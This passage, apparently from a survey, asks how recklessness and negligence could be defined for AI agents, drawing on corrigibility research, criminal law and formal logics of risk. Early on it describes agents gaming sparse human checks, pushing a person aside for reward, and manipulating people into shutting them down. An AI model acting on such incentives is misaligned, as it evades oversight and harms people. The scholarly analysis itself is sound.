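The reward can instead depend on something the agent cannot influence. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a robot at a concert gives out wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 if a human check finds that it made a mistake, but only one customer in a hundred is checked, so it gives everyone a wristband. The solution is to base the reward for drinks on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Giving out wristbands then no longer affects that reward. A customer who looks too young has a 1/3 chance of being an adult, so serving one has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the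 robot refuses.

Other proposals change what the agent gains or loses from shutdown, or how it ranks outcomes. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and argues that the resulting incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down is not so serious. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several safety aims strictly above the task, so the agent gives up any amount of task performance to serve them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses agents that have no preference between histories of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button makes the game longer. They rewarded the agents for choosing each available length equally often.

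*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a construction that meets all of Soares and colleagues' conditions except the one about successors, which it addresses with an extension. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as unsolved, but cites only Soares and colleagues' 2015 paper for this claim.

Designers can also remove an agent's incentives to affect people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way brings a reward of 1. The short way brings 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The paper's agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident,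 it takes the short way. This calculation removes the incentive to push the person in, but it would also leave the agent with no incentive to rescue them.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that this is safe only if the thing at stake is stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. In their simulation of a recommender system, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A person behind a blind corner is not stable, because a robot can injure them without any incentive to do so. If the robot calculated its losses as if its actions could not hurt anyone, it would count only the lost time and would rush however high the risk.

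## How law and philosophy define recklessness

A robot that rushes round a blind corner to save time puts other people at risk without wanting to hurt them. Criminal lawyers call this fault recklessness if the agent knew of the risk, and negligence if it did not know but should have. Greenberg (2023) points out in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction* that the difference often decides whether someone has committed a crime at all, because many serious crimes require at least recklessness.

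### Four mental states

Lawyers call the mental element of a crime its mens rea, or guilty mind. The *Model Penal Code* (1985), which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a template for legislatures, had influenced 34 new state codes by 1983. It recognizes four kinds of mens rea. The table paraphrases their definitions as they apply to the result of an act.

| Mental state | What the agent has in mind | At the corner |
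|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the agent's conscious object to cause the result | Rushes in order to injure someone |
| Knowledge | The agent is aware that the result is practically certain | Rushes to save time, knowing someone is there |
| Recklessness | The agent consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result | Rushes to save time, knowing the risk is 0.1 |
| Negligence | The agent is not aware of such a risk but should be | Rushes because it wrongly assumes nobody is there |

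The *Model Penal Code* applies these mental states to each element of an offense separately. A robot that rushes despite knowing that the risk of injury is 0.1 is rushing on purpose, but is only reckless about the injury. Proof of a more serious state also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one, so someone who meant to kill can still be convicted of reckless killing. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

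### The parts of recklessness

The Code also requires that disregarding the risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. Recklessness therefore has four parts, and only awareness is purely a matter of the agent's mind.

| Part | What decides it | At the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the risk | The agent's mind | The robot put the risk at 0.1 |
| The risk is substantial | An outside standard | The Code gives no number |
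| The risk is unjustifiable | An outside standard, applied to the agent's purpose and what it knew | Rushing has an expected loss of 10, looking a loss of 1 |
| Taking it is a gross deviation | An outside standard, applied to the same facts | The expected loss is ten times what it need be |

Recklessness is thus judged on the facts as the agent believes them to be, but by the law's values rather than the agent's own. Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990) gives the example of someone who thinks it reasonable to attack a person for taking his parking space. His opinion is no defense, because holding it is part of the fault. Similarly, a robot that assigns an injury a loss of only 5 would calculate that a risk of 0.1 is worth taking, but it would still be reckless.

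The definition of recklessness, unlike those of purpose and knowledge, requires the risk to be unjustified. A surgeon who performs a very dangerous operation because it offers the patient the best chance of survival is therefore not reckless. The requirement of a gross deviation also excludes choices that are only slightly worse than the alternative. If the risk at the corner were 0.012, rushing would have an expected loss of 1.2 and looking would have a loss of 1, so rushing would be wrong but hardly a gross deviation.

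The Code's wording leaves open whether an agent must be aware that a risk is substantial, or only aware of a risk that is in fact substantial. Suppose the robot estimated the risk at 0.001 when it was really 0.1. It was aware of the risk but not of how large it was, and on its own estimate, rushing was the better choice. It is more natural to call this robot negligent than reckless, since its fault lies in how it estimated the risk, not in how it acted on the estimate.

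When an offense requires recklessly causing a result, the harm must also fall within the risk the agent knew about. Harm outside that risk can still count if it happens to a different person, or if it is the same kind of harm and was not too remote or accidental. If the robot misses everyone at the corner, but the noise startles a cat that trips someone two floors up, the robot was reckless but did not recklessly cause that injury.

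### Three English tests

English judges have changed their minds twice about whether recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The older test comes from the Court of Criminal Appeal's *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham tore a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the coins in it and did not turn off the gas at a nearby tap. Gas seeped through the wall and partly asphyxiated Sarah Wade, who was asleep next door. He was charged with "maliciously" causing her to take a noxious thing, and the trial judge told the jury that malicious meant wicked. The appeal judges held that the wickedness of stealing the meter was not enough. Cunningham had to either intend the particular kind of harm or foresee that it might occur and go on regardless. They quashed the conviction because the jury had not considered what he foresaw.

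In *Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords considered the case of a man who had set fire to a hotel in revenge and said he was too drunk to notice that he was endangering lives. Lord Diplock proposed a broader test of recklessness, which Crosby's *Recklessness* (2008) examines in detail. Under this test, a person is reckless if his act creates a risk that would be obvious to an ordinary prudent person, and he either recognizes some risk and goes on or gives the possibility no thought. In *Elliott v C*, a court applied the test to a 14-year-old girl of limited intelligence who had burned down a shed. She was reckless by this standard, even though she would not have seen the risk if she had thought about it. The legal scholar Glanville Williams called the *Caldwell* test "almost universally deplored" in *The unresolved problem of recklessness* (1988).

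The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers behind a shop and thrown them under a bin. The fire spread and caused £1 million of damage. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, the boys had expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, and everyone accepted that they had not appreciated the risk. Under *R v G*, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and, in the circumstances known to him, it is unreasonable to take that risk.

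The table applies the wording of each test to six cases.

| Is this person reckless? | *Cunningham* | *Caldwell* | *R v G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of an obvious risk and has no good reason to take it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives no thought to an obvious risk | No | Yes | No |
| Could not have seen the risk even by thinking | No | Yes, if others would | No |
| Thinks about the risk and wrongly concludes there is none | No | No | No |
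| Is an expert and unreasonably takes a risk that only experts would see | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takes a known risk for a very good reason | Yes, read literally | Yes, if it is obvious | No |

*Caldwell* gives its strangest results in the middle rows, where it convicts a girl who could not have done better but acquits an arrogant adult who considers an obvious risk and dismisses it. Crosby notes that no defendant ever succeeded with that defense. A martial artist named Shimmen kicked at a shop window to impress his friends, meaning to miss by two inches, and broke it. He tried the defense and failed because he believed only that he had removed as much of the risk as possible, not all of it. Duff remarks that even a slight risk to someone else's window is not worth taking to show off.

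The test in *R v G* gives sensible results in all these cases except, perhaps, that of the person who never thinks about an obvious risk. Crosby objects that a jury must now acquit a defendant who did not foresee the danger, even if he could and should have foreseen it. Crosby would instead ask why the defendant gave the danger no thought.

### Possible or probable harm

Jurisdictions that require awareness differ on how likely the harm must seem to the agent. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions* compares their definitions. The last column applies them to a robot that rushes when the risk of harm is 0.1.

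| Jurisdiction | What the accused must foresee | Is the robot reckless? |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria; New South Wales for murder | Harm is probable | Probably not |
| New South Wales for other offenses against the person; common law of the Australian Capital Territory | Harm is possible | Yes |
| Australian federal law; Northern Territory; some offenses in South Australia | A substantial risk, which it is unjustifiable to take | Depends on "substantial" |
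| Canada | Harm is likely or probable | Probably not |
| England, Wales and Northern Ireland | A risk, which it is unreasonable to take | Yes |

In Victoria, "probable" means likely to happen, and knowing that harm might occur is not enough. But the official guide to the Australian federal code, which the Commission quotes, says that "probable" need not mean more likely than not. The guide also says the drafters seem to have chosen "substantial risk" for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning".

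English law sets no minimum probability of harm for recklessness. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions*, it instead limits recklessness to risks that were unreasonable to take. This is better than a probability threshold, which ignores both how bad the harm would be and how easily the agent could have avoided it. The robot at the corner could have avoided a one-in-ten chance of injuring someone by giving up a single unit of time. Requiring only that harm be possible would make the definition too broad, since every driver knows that an accident is possible.

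One argument for a threshold is that it keeps recklessness close to intention. Duff imagines a man throwing debris off a roof he is repairing, knowing that someone might be passing below but thinking it unlikely. If he injures a passer-by, Duff thinks it harsh to convict him of the same offense as someone who expected to hit a person. That is a good reason to punish the two differently, but a judge can do that in sentencing and still find the roof repairer reckless.

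### Recklessness as choosing a known risk

Philosophers disagree about why awareness should matter. On the most common view, which Duff describes and then criticizes, people are responsible for what they choose, and they can choose to take a risk only if they believe there is one. An intentional wrongdoer chooses the harm, a reckless one chooses only the risk of it, and a negligent one chooses neither. This view explains why the law usually treats recklessness as less serious than intention and more serious than negligence.

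On this account, a person's feelings don't affect whether he is reckless. Someone who sets fire to a hotel is reckless if he knows he is endangering the guests, even if he feels terrible about them and hopes they all escape. He is not reckless toward them if he doesn't know they are there, even if he cares nothing for them. Greenberg describes a foreman who knows that a building site is unsafe but reluctantly keeps the work going to meet a deadline. The foreman is reckless even though he would be relieved if nobody got hurt.

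A person can be aware of a risk without consciously thinking "this might kill someone". Drivers, for example, constantly adjust to the road without commenting on it to themselves. Duff distinguishes knowledge that is merely stored from knowledge that a person is using to guide their actions, and recklessness requires the second kind. A robot that stores accident statistics but does not use them to choose its speed would not be aware of the risk in this sense.

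### Recklessness as practical indifference

Duff himself holds that recklessness consists in practical indifference, a lack of concern shown in a person's actions. This indifference is not a feeling, so the regretful foreman can still be indifferent. A person can also show it by failing to notice a risk.

Duff argues for this from a Scottish case, *Miller and Denovan*. Two young men robbed someone, and Miller hit the victim on the head with a piece of wood so hard that he died. Miller may not have realized that the blow could kill, but the court convicted him of murder. Duff compares him with a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he is in the pub with friends and has forgotten about it. The bride will not be impressed by the explanation that it slipped his mind. The argument runs as follows:

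1. What people notice depends partly on what they care about.
2. With no emergency to distract him, the bridegroom could not have forgotten the wedding if he had cared about his bride at all. Forgetting it therefore showed that he did not care.
3. The danger of death is so closely bound up with a violent blow to the head that Miller could have missed it only if he cared nothing for the victim's life.
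4. So the attack displayed indifference to the victim's life, whether or not Miller noticed the danger.
5. That indifference is also what makes it reckless to take such a risk knowingly.
6. Miller could have avoided the risk by not attacking, so he is responsible for it.
7. Therefore Miller was reckless even if he did not notice that he might kill.

The argument depends most on steps 2 and 3, which infer indifference from a failure to notice. People sometimes forget things they care about deeply, and a robber may be too frightened to think. Duff accepts that the inference often fails. A distracted parent can miss a child's sudden illness, and a driver can miss a hazard after a shock. Faulkner, a sailor, went to steal rum from his ship's spirit room, lit a match to see by, and burned the ship. Duff considers him grossly negligent but not reckless, partly because he also endangered his own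 life. The jury should ask whether anything other than indifference could explain why the defendant failed to notice the risk.

This test is narrower than the one in *Caldwell*. It clears the girl who burned down the shed, since indifference was not why she failed to see the risk. It also clears Caldwell of recklessly endangering life, unless his drunkenness counts against him, because he meant only to damage property and may have overlooked the guests. English law had already used a similar test for child neglect. In *Sheppard*, Lord Diplock said that a parent who fails to realize a child needs a doctor can still be guilty if they fail to realize it because they do not care.

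Step 5 is also open to question. Indifference may be a fault both in a person who notices a risk and in one who doesn't, but it does not follow that they are equally at fault, because the one who notices may also have done something worse.

### A defense of awareness

Greenberg argues that they have. His main target is a later version of Duff's view, from 2019, on which a reckless person accepts or endorses the risk as one worth taking. The risk in an act is a reason not to do it, and accepting the risk is one way of responding to that reason. But people can respond only to reasons they are aware of. Someone who is about to hammer through a neighbor's wall, but stops because he is tired, has not responded to the danger to the wall. Likewise, nobody can accept a risk without knowing about it. Miller's failure to notice may show that he cared too little about human life in general, but not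 that he accepted this risk of death.

This is convincing, but it does not refute the 1990 version, which requires only indifference. Williams had argued that people cannot be indifferent to a risk they don't know about. Greenberg is not sure of this and relies on a different objection. If a life is at stake and someone is able to pay attention, simply not doing so seems as bad as being indifferent. The girl in *Elliott v C* seems less culpable only because she lacked that ability, or because only property was at stake. Duff's line between recklessness and negligence would then disappear in the cases that matter most.

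Indifference and inattention are different even when a life is at stake. Suppose two robots rush without first checking for people. Both are able to check, and neither is aware of any risk. The first doesn't check because it gives injuries no weight. The second gives them full weight but skips the check because of a timing fault. If both knew that the risk was 0.1, only the second would check. Miller and Faulkner may have differed in the same way.

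Greenberg's positive argument is stronger. He compares a man who knows he might break a window with a martial arts kick, and does, to a woman who fells a tree onto a window because she didn't notice the risk. Both had a reason to stop, and she could have discovered hers by paying attention. But the man already knew his, so he had an extra opportunity to act on it and went ahead anyway, which makes him more culpable, other things being equal.

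Other things are often not equal, however. The reluctant foreman had the extra opportunity and Miller may not have had it, yet few people would think the foreman worse. So the argument shows that awareness makes a fault worse, but not that every reckless act is worse than every negligent one. That is enough to justify using awareness to separate recklessness from negligence. Practical indifference is then a further fault that can accompany either. Awareness is also easier to establish than practical indifference, since Duff's test requires knowing why someone failed to notice a risk.

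### Negligence

A negligent agent creates an unreasonable risk that it should have noticed but did not. Under the *Model Penal Code*, negligence and recklessness both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation from a standard of conduct. For negligence, the deviation is the failure to notice the risk, and the standard is the care that a reasonable person would take in the agent's situation.

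Some lawyers deny that negligence is a form of mens rea, because it is the absence of a thought. Duff replies that people can be at fault for not using abilities they have. He therefore requires that the agent could have taken the care it failed to take, a condition the Code does not spell out. Someone who drives too badly to notice hazards can still be negligent if they could have realized that they were unfit to drive.

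At the corner, the robot was negligent if its camera showed a shadow on the floor and it ignored the shadow, although it could have worked out that someone was there. If its sensors could not have detected anyone and it had no reason to suspect this limitation, the robot was not negligent, although the company that chose the sensors may have been.

Greenberg notes that making negligence a crime leads people to take fewer risks, and so restricts their freedom more than a law against recklessness does. This helps explain why legislatures usually criminalize negligence only when it causes serious harm, such as death.

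### What a formal definition would have to supply

To turn these definitions into formulas, one has to settle several things that a court can leave to a jury:

- The options open to the agent, the probability of harm under each, and whether a low probability is enough.
- What counts as awareness. The agent's estimate of the risk must play a part in its choice, and the definition must say what happens if the estimate is much too low.
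- The values of the harm, the precaution and the purpose of the act. Someone other than the agent has to set these. If only gross deviations count, the definition also needs a margin.
- For negligence, the probability the agent should have assigned, given the evidence it had or could have obtained, and whether it was able to reach that figure.
- Whether the harm has to occur. A rush round an empty corner can be reckless, but an offense of causing injury also requires an injury that falls within the risk.
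- For practical indifference, why the agent missed the risk. The probabilities and values at the moment of choice do not settle this, so the definition also has to cover what would have made the agent check.

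## Recklessness in logic and probability

Logicians have tried to formalize recklessness in two main ways. One uses only what an agent knows and guarantees. The other compares the risk an agent took with the risks it could have taken instead.

### Mental states as kinds of obligation

Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, does not describe the reckless agent's state of mind directly. He defines several kinds of obligation and matches mental states in criminal law to ways of breaching them. His logic is a version of stit in which choices take effect at the next moment, so [a xstit]ψ means that a guarantees that ψ will be true then. A special statement V is true whenever a violation has occurred. Every obligation has the form

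□(breach condition → [a xstit]V).

This means that any choice agent a makes at this moment guarantees a violation if it meets the breach condition. Let ψ be "nobody gets hurt", the opposite of φ.

| Obligation | Breach condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | ¬[a xstit]ψ | a does not guarantee safety |
| Reckless | ¬K_a[a xstit]ψ | a does not knowingly guarantee safety |
| Knowingly reckless | K_a¬[a xstit]ψ | a knows that it is not guaranteeing safety |
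| Knowing | K_a[a xstit]¬ψ | a knowingly guarantees an injury |

An agent can therefore breach the "reckless obligation" through recklessness alone. Broersen also defines a weaker form of strict liability, which an agent breaches only by guaranteeing an injury, [a xstit]¬ψ. He leaves out purpose because his logic does not represent goals.

In *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea* (2010 revision, published 2011), Broersen names a "knowingly reckless" mode that the law does not recognize. He takes its appearance as a sign that legal classifications could be finer.

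Ignorance of the law is no excuse under any of these obligations, because an agent can guarantee V without knowing that it does. Broersen allows the excuse by replacing [a xstit]V with K_a[a xstit]V.

### Which obligation is the strictest

Each breach condition in this chain implies the next:

K_a[a xstit]¬ψ ⇒ K_a¬[a xstit]ψ ⇒ ¬[a xstit]ψ ⇒ ¬K_a[a xstit]ψ.

- **Knowing to knowingly reckless:** No choice can guarantee both an injury and safety. An agent that knows it is guaranteeing an injury therefore knows that it is not guaranteeing safety.
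- **Knowingly reckless to strict liability:** Whatever an agent knows is true.
- **Strict liability to reckless:** An agent that does not guarantee safety cannot know that it does, again because whatever it knows is true.

The obligations imply one another in the opposite order. Suppose a has the reckless obligation, so it commits a violation whenever it does not knowingly guarantee safety. If it does not guarantee safety, it does not knowingly guarantee it and so commits a violation, which means it also has the strict-liability obligation. By the same reasoning, the strict-liability obligation implies the knowingly reckless one, which implies the knowing one.

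This order conflicts with Broersen's own ranking. He holds that a prohibition is stronger the fewer excuses it allows, and he ranks strict liability highest because it allows no excuse about the agent's state of mind. But his reckless obligation is stricter than his strict-liability one. For example, a robot that rushes round an empty corner guarantees that nobody gets hurt but doesn't know this, so it breaches the reckless obligation even though it meets the strict-liability one. The draft and the revision both keep the ranking, and both describe it as desirable that the reckless obligation implies the strict-liability one.

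The reckless formula makes sense for an offense of endangering people, which does not require an injury. But the revision describes the reckless agent as liable because it took a risk that led to an unlawful outcome, and the formula contains no such outcome. Adding one would make every harmful accident reckless, so recklessness would add nothing to strict liability. This is because anyone whose act results in an injury did not guarantee safety, and so did not know that they were guaranteeing it.

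### Ignorance without awareness

The formula also does not distinguish recklessness from inadvertence. In both versions of the paper, K is based on an equivalence relation between situations that the agent cannot tell apart. K therefore satisfies negative introspection, which means that if an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it. In symbols, ¬K_a[a xstit]ψ implies K_a¬K_a[a xstit]ψ.

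Suppose three robots rush around a corner and hit someone. The first had put the risk at 0.1, the second was wrongly certain that the corner was empty, and the third had never considered that people might be there. None of them knew that rushing was safe, so all three breach the reckless obligation. The logic also implies that all three were aware of their ignorance. But only the first was reckless in the legal sense, and the others were at most negligent.

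Broersen treats negligence as a form of strict liability. He argues that a negligent agent is liable whatever it knew, and that the only difference from other strict liability is that people can debate what a normal person could foresee. But whether an agent was negligent depends on how that debate is settled. One could represent the standard with another operator, K*, for what a careful agent would have known from the same evidence. A robot that ignored a person's shadow on the floor would then satisfy K*_r[r xstit]¬ψ but not K_r[r xstit]¬ψ.

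Broersen's account of the guilty act raises a related problem, because it implies that nobody can recklessly cause an injury without knowing that it will happen. Broersen argues that someone who unknowingly carries a deadly disease and infects a stranger by sitting next to them on a train has committed no guilty act, since a voluntary act requires knowing what one is doing. Both of his definitions of voluntary action require K_a[a xstit]φ. Under either one, a robot that injures someone at a blind corner has committed no guilty act, because it did not know it would injure anyone.

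The *Model Penal Code*'s list of involuntary acts, which Broersen quotes, is much narrower. It covers reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or hypnosis, and other movements that do not come from the person's own effort or determination. Taking a seat on a train is none of these, so it is better to say that the passenger acted voluntarily but lacked the mental element.

### The operators at the corner

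The table applies the four obligations to a robot that has to see to it that nobody gets hurt.

| At the corner | Strict liability | Reckless | Knowingly reckless | Knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes, someone is already there | Breach | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Rushes, nobody is there or can arrive | No breach | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Rushes, someone may step out at that moment | Breach | Breach | Breach | No breach |
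| Rushes, knows that someone is there | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Looks first | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The knowingly reckless mode gives different verdicts in the first and third rows, although the robot takes the same risk on the same information. If the person's position is already settled, the robot considers it possible that the corner is empty and that rushing would guarantee safety, so it doesn't know that it is failing to guarantee safety. If the person may still step out, rushing cannot guarantee safety, and the robot knows this. Active responsibility has the same weakness.

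In the third row, the robot breaches the strict-liability obligation even if nobody steps out. Broersen accepts this kind of result because he does not want agents to escape an obligation when other people happen to bring about the required outcome. But a strict-liability offense of causing injury would require an injury. Under his weaker form of strict liability, the robot does not breach the obligation if nobody gets hurt, which is a better result, but it also does not breach it if the person steps out.

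The reckless obligation gives the same verdict in both versions of the corner. However, it treats a risk of one in a million like a risk of one in ten, and it does not allow for justified risks. A surgeon who cannot guarantee that a patient will survive breaches an obligation to save the patient whether or not the surgeon operates. Broersen could count an act as a breach only if the agent had a safe alternative. But this would excuse a surgeon who chose the more dangerous of two risky operations for no reason, and the definition would need probabilities to distinguish the two operations.

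### Responsibility for a risk

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, start from counterfactual responsibility and drop the requirement that the harm occurred. They point out that people can commit an offense by leaving a gun within a child's reach or driving recklessly, even if nobody gets hurt. They consider three ways in which a group G can be responsible for a risk of φ:

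- **Exceeding a threshold:** The risk was above a fixed number α, and G knew a strategy that would have kept it at or below α.
- **Not minimizing the risk:** For some number r, the risk was at least r, and G knew a strategy that would have kept it below r.
- **Raising the risk:** The risk was higher than on the previous step, and G knew a strategy that would not have raised it.

Each definition also requires that no smaller group within G had such a strategy. The printed formula for the threshold version mistakenly repeats G in this clause instead of referring to the smaller group. Taken literally, the formula would prevent any group of two or more from being responsible.

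In the medical example, an agent prescribes one of three treatments for a patient who would otherwise die with probability 0.6. Treatments A, B and C lower this probability to 0.55, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. In the other example, a self-driving car can keep its speed, speed up or stop at a parking lot. The table uses a threshold of 0.2 for the treatments and 0.001 for the car.

| Choice | Risk | Exceeds the threshold | Does not minimize the risk | Raises the risk |
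|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.55 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment B | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment C | 0.1 | No | No | No |
| Car speeds up | 0.005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001 | No | Yes | No |
| Car stops | 0 | No | No | No |

These verdicts do not depend on whether the patient dies or the car crashes. Under ordinary counterfactual responsibility, the agent is not responsible for the patient's death whichever treatment it prescribes, because no treatment is certain to prevent it. The car is responsible for a crash even if it merely kept its speed, because it could have stopped.

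The table takes the car's risks from the formal model. The text of the paper gives them as .001% and .005%, which are a hundred times smaller. Using these smaller figures doesn't change the comparisons between options, but a car that speeds up no longer exceeds a threshold of 0.001, because .005% is only 0.00005.

A fixed threshold has another defect. If α were 0.05, none of the treatments would meet it, so the agent could prescribe treatment A without being responsible, even though C would have reduced the risk of death from 0.55 to 0.1. Gladyshev and colleagues observe that laws about endangerment rarely give a number. They consider their logic, more than any one definition, to be the main contribution, and they expect different applications to need different definitions.

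The logic has to express comparisons between the probabilities of the same outcome in different states, which most probability logics cannot do. Gladyshev and colleagues make this possible by allowing only finitely many probability values, so that "for some number r" can be written as a finite list of alternatives. They prove that their axioms are complete and that checking a formula takes time at most proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula.

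### When the risk is counted

Whether an action counts as raising the risk depends on the baseline. In this logic, the probability of φ in a state is the probability that the step leading to that state would result in φ. The model therefore assigns the 0.6 risk for an untreated patient to the step before the agent chose, when it should assign it to the choice of no treatment.

The comparison with the previous step matters when an agent takes several risks in a row. Suppose a robot leaves a safe corridor and rushes round two corners, with a 0.1 risk of injuring someone at each. The first rush raises the risk from 0 to 0.1, but the second leaves it at 0.1. A robot that rushed round every corner would therefore be responsible only for the first rush. A better definition would compare the risk with that of a default act, such as giving no treatment or keeping the same speed. But someone other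 than the agent would have to choose the default, because a robot whose default was to rush would never raise the risk by rushing.

The verdict also depends on when chance determines whether someone is there. If the person may step out as the robot rushes, rushing carries a 0.1 risk, and the robot fails to minimize it whether or not anyone gets hurt. But if the model has separate starting states for "someone is there" and "nobody is there", rushing has a risk of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. A robot that starts in the second state takes no risk, so it is not responsible. To get the same verdict in both versions, the modeler has to treat the person's position as if chance decided it during the rush. The probabilities in this logic describe the situation, not the agent's beliefs, so the robot's own estimate of 0.1 does not appear in the model.

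For groups, the definitions improve on some earlier measures. Suppose two robots rush at the same time, and either alone would injure anyone there. On the earlier measures, each robot has a degree of blame of only 0.05 and a degree of blameworthiness of 0. Under Gladyshev and colleagues' definition, the pair is responsible for not minimizing the risk, because both could have looked. But neither robot is individually responsible, because neither could have guaranteed a lower risk regardless of what the other did. A court, by contrast, could convict each of two drivers who raced each other through a crowd, without treating them as a single agent.

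### Knowing of a safer option

A reckless agent is aware of the risk it takes. Gladyshev and colleagues' definitions require something else, namely that the agent knew how to keep the risk low. A robot can know that looking is safe without realizing that rushing is dangerous. If it rushes because it thinks both are safe, it meets their definition of not minimizing the risk, but it is at most negligent. Their language can express the missing condition. For a robot that rushed, one would add that on the previous step

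K_r[rush] Pr(φ) ≥ r,

which means that the robot knew that rushing carried a risk of at least r.

Their knowledge condition can also be too strict. Suppose a robot cannot tell which of two situations it is in:

| | Risk if it rushes | Risk if it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Clear floor | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Crowded floor | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The robot knows that slowing down is safer in either situation. Yet under the definition, it is not responsible if it rushes when the floor is clear. It would be responsible only if it knew that slowing down keeps the risk below some number r, where r is at most 0.1, the risk it took. It doesn't know this, because as far as it knows, the risk of slowing down could be 0.2. If it rushes when the floor is crowded, r can be 0.3, so it is responsible. It would be better to require only that the robot knew some other option was less risky than the one it took.

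None of the three definitions accounts for why the agent took the risk. Gladyshev and colleagues introduce the idea of raising the risk partly because a car's safest option, stopping, is not always desirable. But an ambulance that speeds up to save a dying patient also raises the risk of a crash, and may be justified. Gladyshev and colleagues also suggest a tolerance ε, so that an agent is responsible only if it exceeds an achievable level of risk by at least ε. This is a little like the legal requirement of a gross deviation. But ε measures only probability, so the same tolerance would apply to a scuffed shoe and a death unless someone adjusted it for the severity of the harm.

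### Measures of risk and negligence

Hiller and colleagues define their two measures, which disagree about the vehicles on the two-lane street, for each of an agent's choices. They distinguish uncertainty that has a known probability from uncertainty that does not. A scenario settles everything that has no known probability, including what the other agents will do and which of the indistinguishable situations is the actual one. For a scenario ζ, let ω(ζ) be the lowest probability of a bad outcome that the agent could achieve before choosing, and let ω(a, ζ) be the lowest it could still achieve after choosing a. Then

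risk(a) = the highest value of ω(a, ζ) − ω(ζ) over all scenarios ζ

negligence(a) = risk(a) − the smallest risk of any available act.

The risk measure is thus the most that a choice could reduce the agent's chance of avoiding harm. In one of their examples, an autonomous vehicle approaches a deer. Swerving avoids a crash with probability p, while driving straight causes a crash only if the deer stays where it is. Suppose p = 0.2. If the deer moves, swerving raises the probability of a crash from 0 to 0.8. If the deer stays, driving straight raises the probability from 0.8 to 1.

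| Choice | Extra risk if the deer moves | Extra risk if the deer stays | Risk measure | Negligence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Keep straight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

This result is sensible if the vehicle has no information about what the deer will do. If it knows that the deer will stay with probability 0.9, keeping straight leads to a crash with probability 0.9, and swerving leads to one with probability 0.8. Swerving then scores 0 on both measures, and keeping straight scores 0.1. The modeler must therefore decide whether the vehicle's evidence is good enough to assign a probability to the deer's behavior.

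These measures give the lucky robot and the unlucky one the same score, but in the corner case the score for rushing changes tenfold depending on whether the person's position is settled before or after the robot chooses. If the person may step out after the robot has chosen, rushing scores 0.1 on both measures. If the person's position is already settled but hidden from the robot, each possible position is a separate scenario. The score then comes from the worst scenario, regardless of its 0.1 probability, so rushing scores 1. Looking scores 0 in both versions.

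Besides equal treatment of situations that the agent can't tell apart, Hiller and colleagues consider two axioms for single choices:

- **Avoidance:** An act scores 0 if it is certain to avoid harm and every alternative is certain to cause it.
- **Full contribution:** An act scores 1 if it is certain to cause harm and every alternative is certain to avoid it.

No measure can satisfy avoidance, full contribution and equal treatment together, for much the same reason as in the case of the two vehicles. If a robot must take one of two corridors and a person is hidden in one of them, the risk measure gives the robot 1 for either corridor, which violates avoidance. The negligence measure gives it 0 for either, which violates full contribution but is closer to the law here, since it would be strange to call a robot reckless or negligent when it had no better choice.

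To combine several choices, Hiller and colleagues recommend the formula

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the scores of the separate choices. If an operator twice ignores a warning that a machine has a 90% chance of breaking down, the total score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, even if the operator then repairs the machine. Similarly, a robot that rushes round ten corners scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, if each rush scores 0.1. This is more reasonable than the definition of raising the risk, which counts only the first rush.

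This is provably the only aggregation function that meets four conditions. The total depends linearly on each score and does not depend on who made which choice or when. A score of 0 leaves the total unchanged, and a score of 1 makes the total 1.

The negligence measure quantifies how much avoidable risk an agent took. Such risk is a component of both recklessness and negligence, so the measure cannot distinguish them. Despite its name, it does not represent inadvertence, because Hiller and colleagues assume that all the agents know the full structure of the decision and therefore know when a choice is risky.

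### Recklessness in a company

A company can be reckless or negligent about what its AI systems do. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure this by how well the company can find things out. A "pipeline" is a procedure for establishing whether some statement is true, such as searching records, having a language model summarize them and then checking the summary. If T is the expected cost of running the pipeline, τ is a reference cost and ε is its total error rate, its score is

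(1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ).

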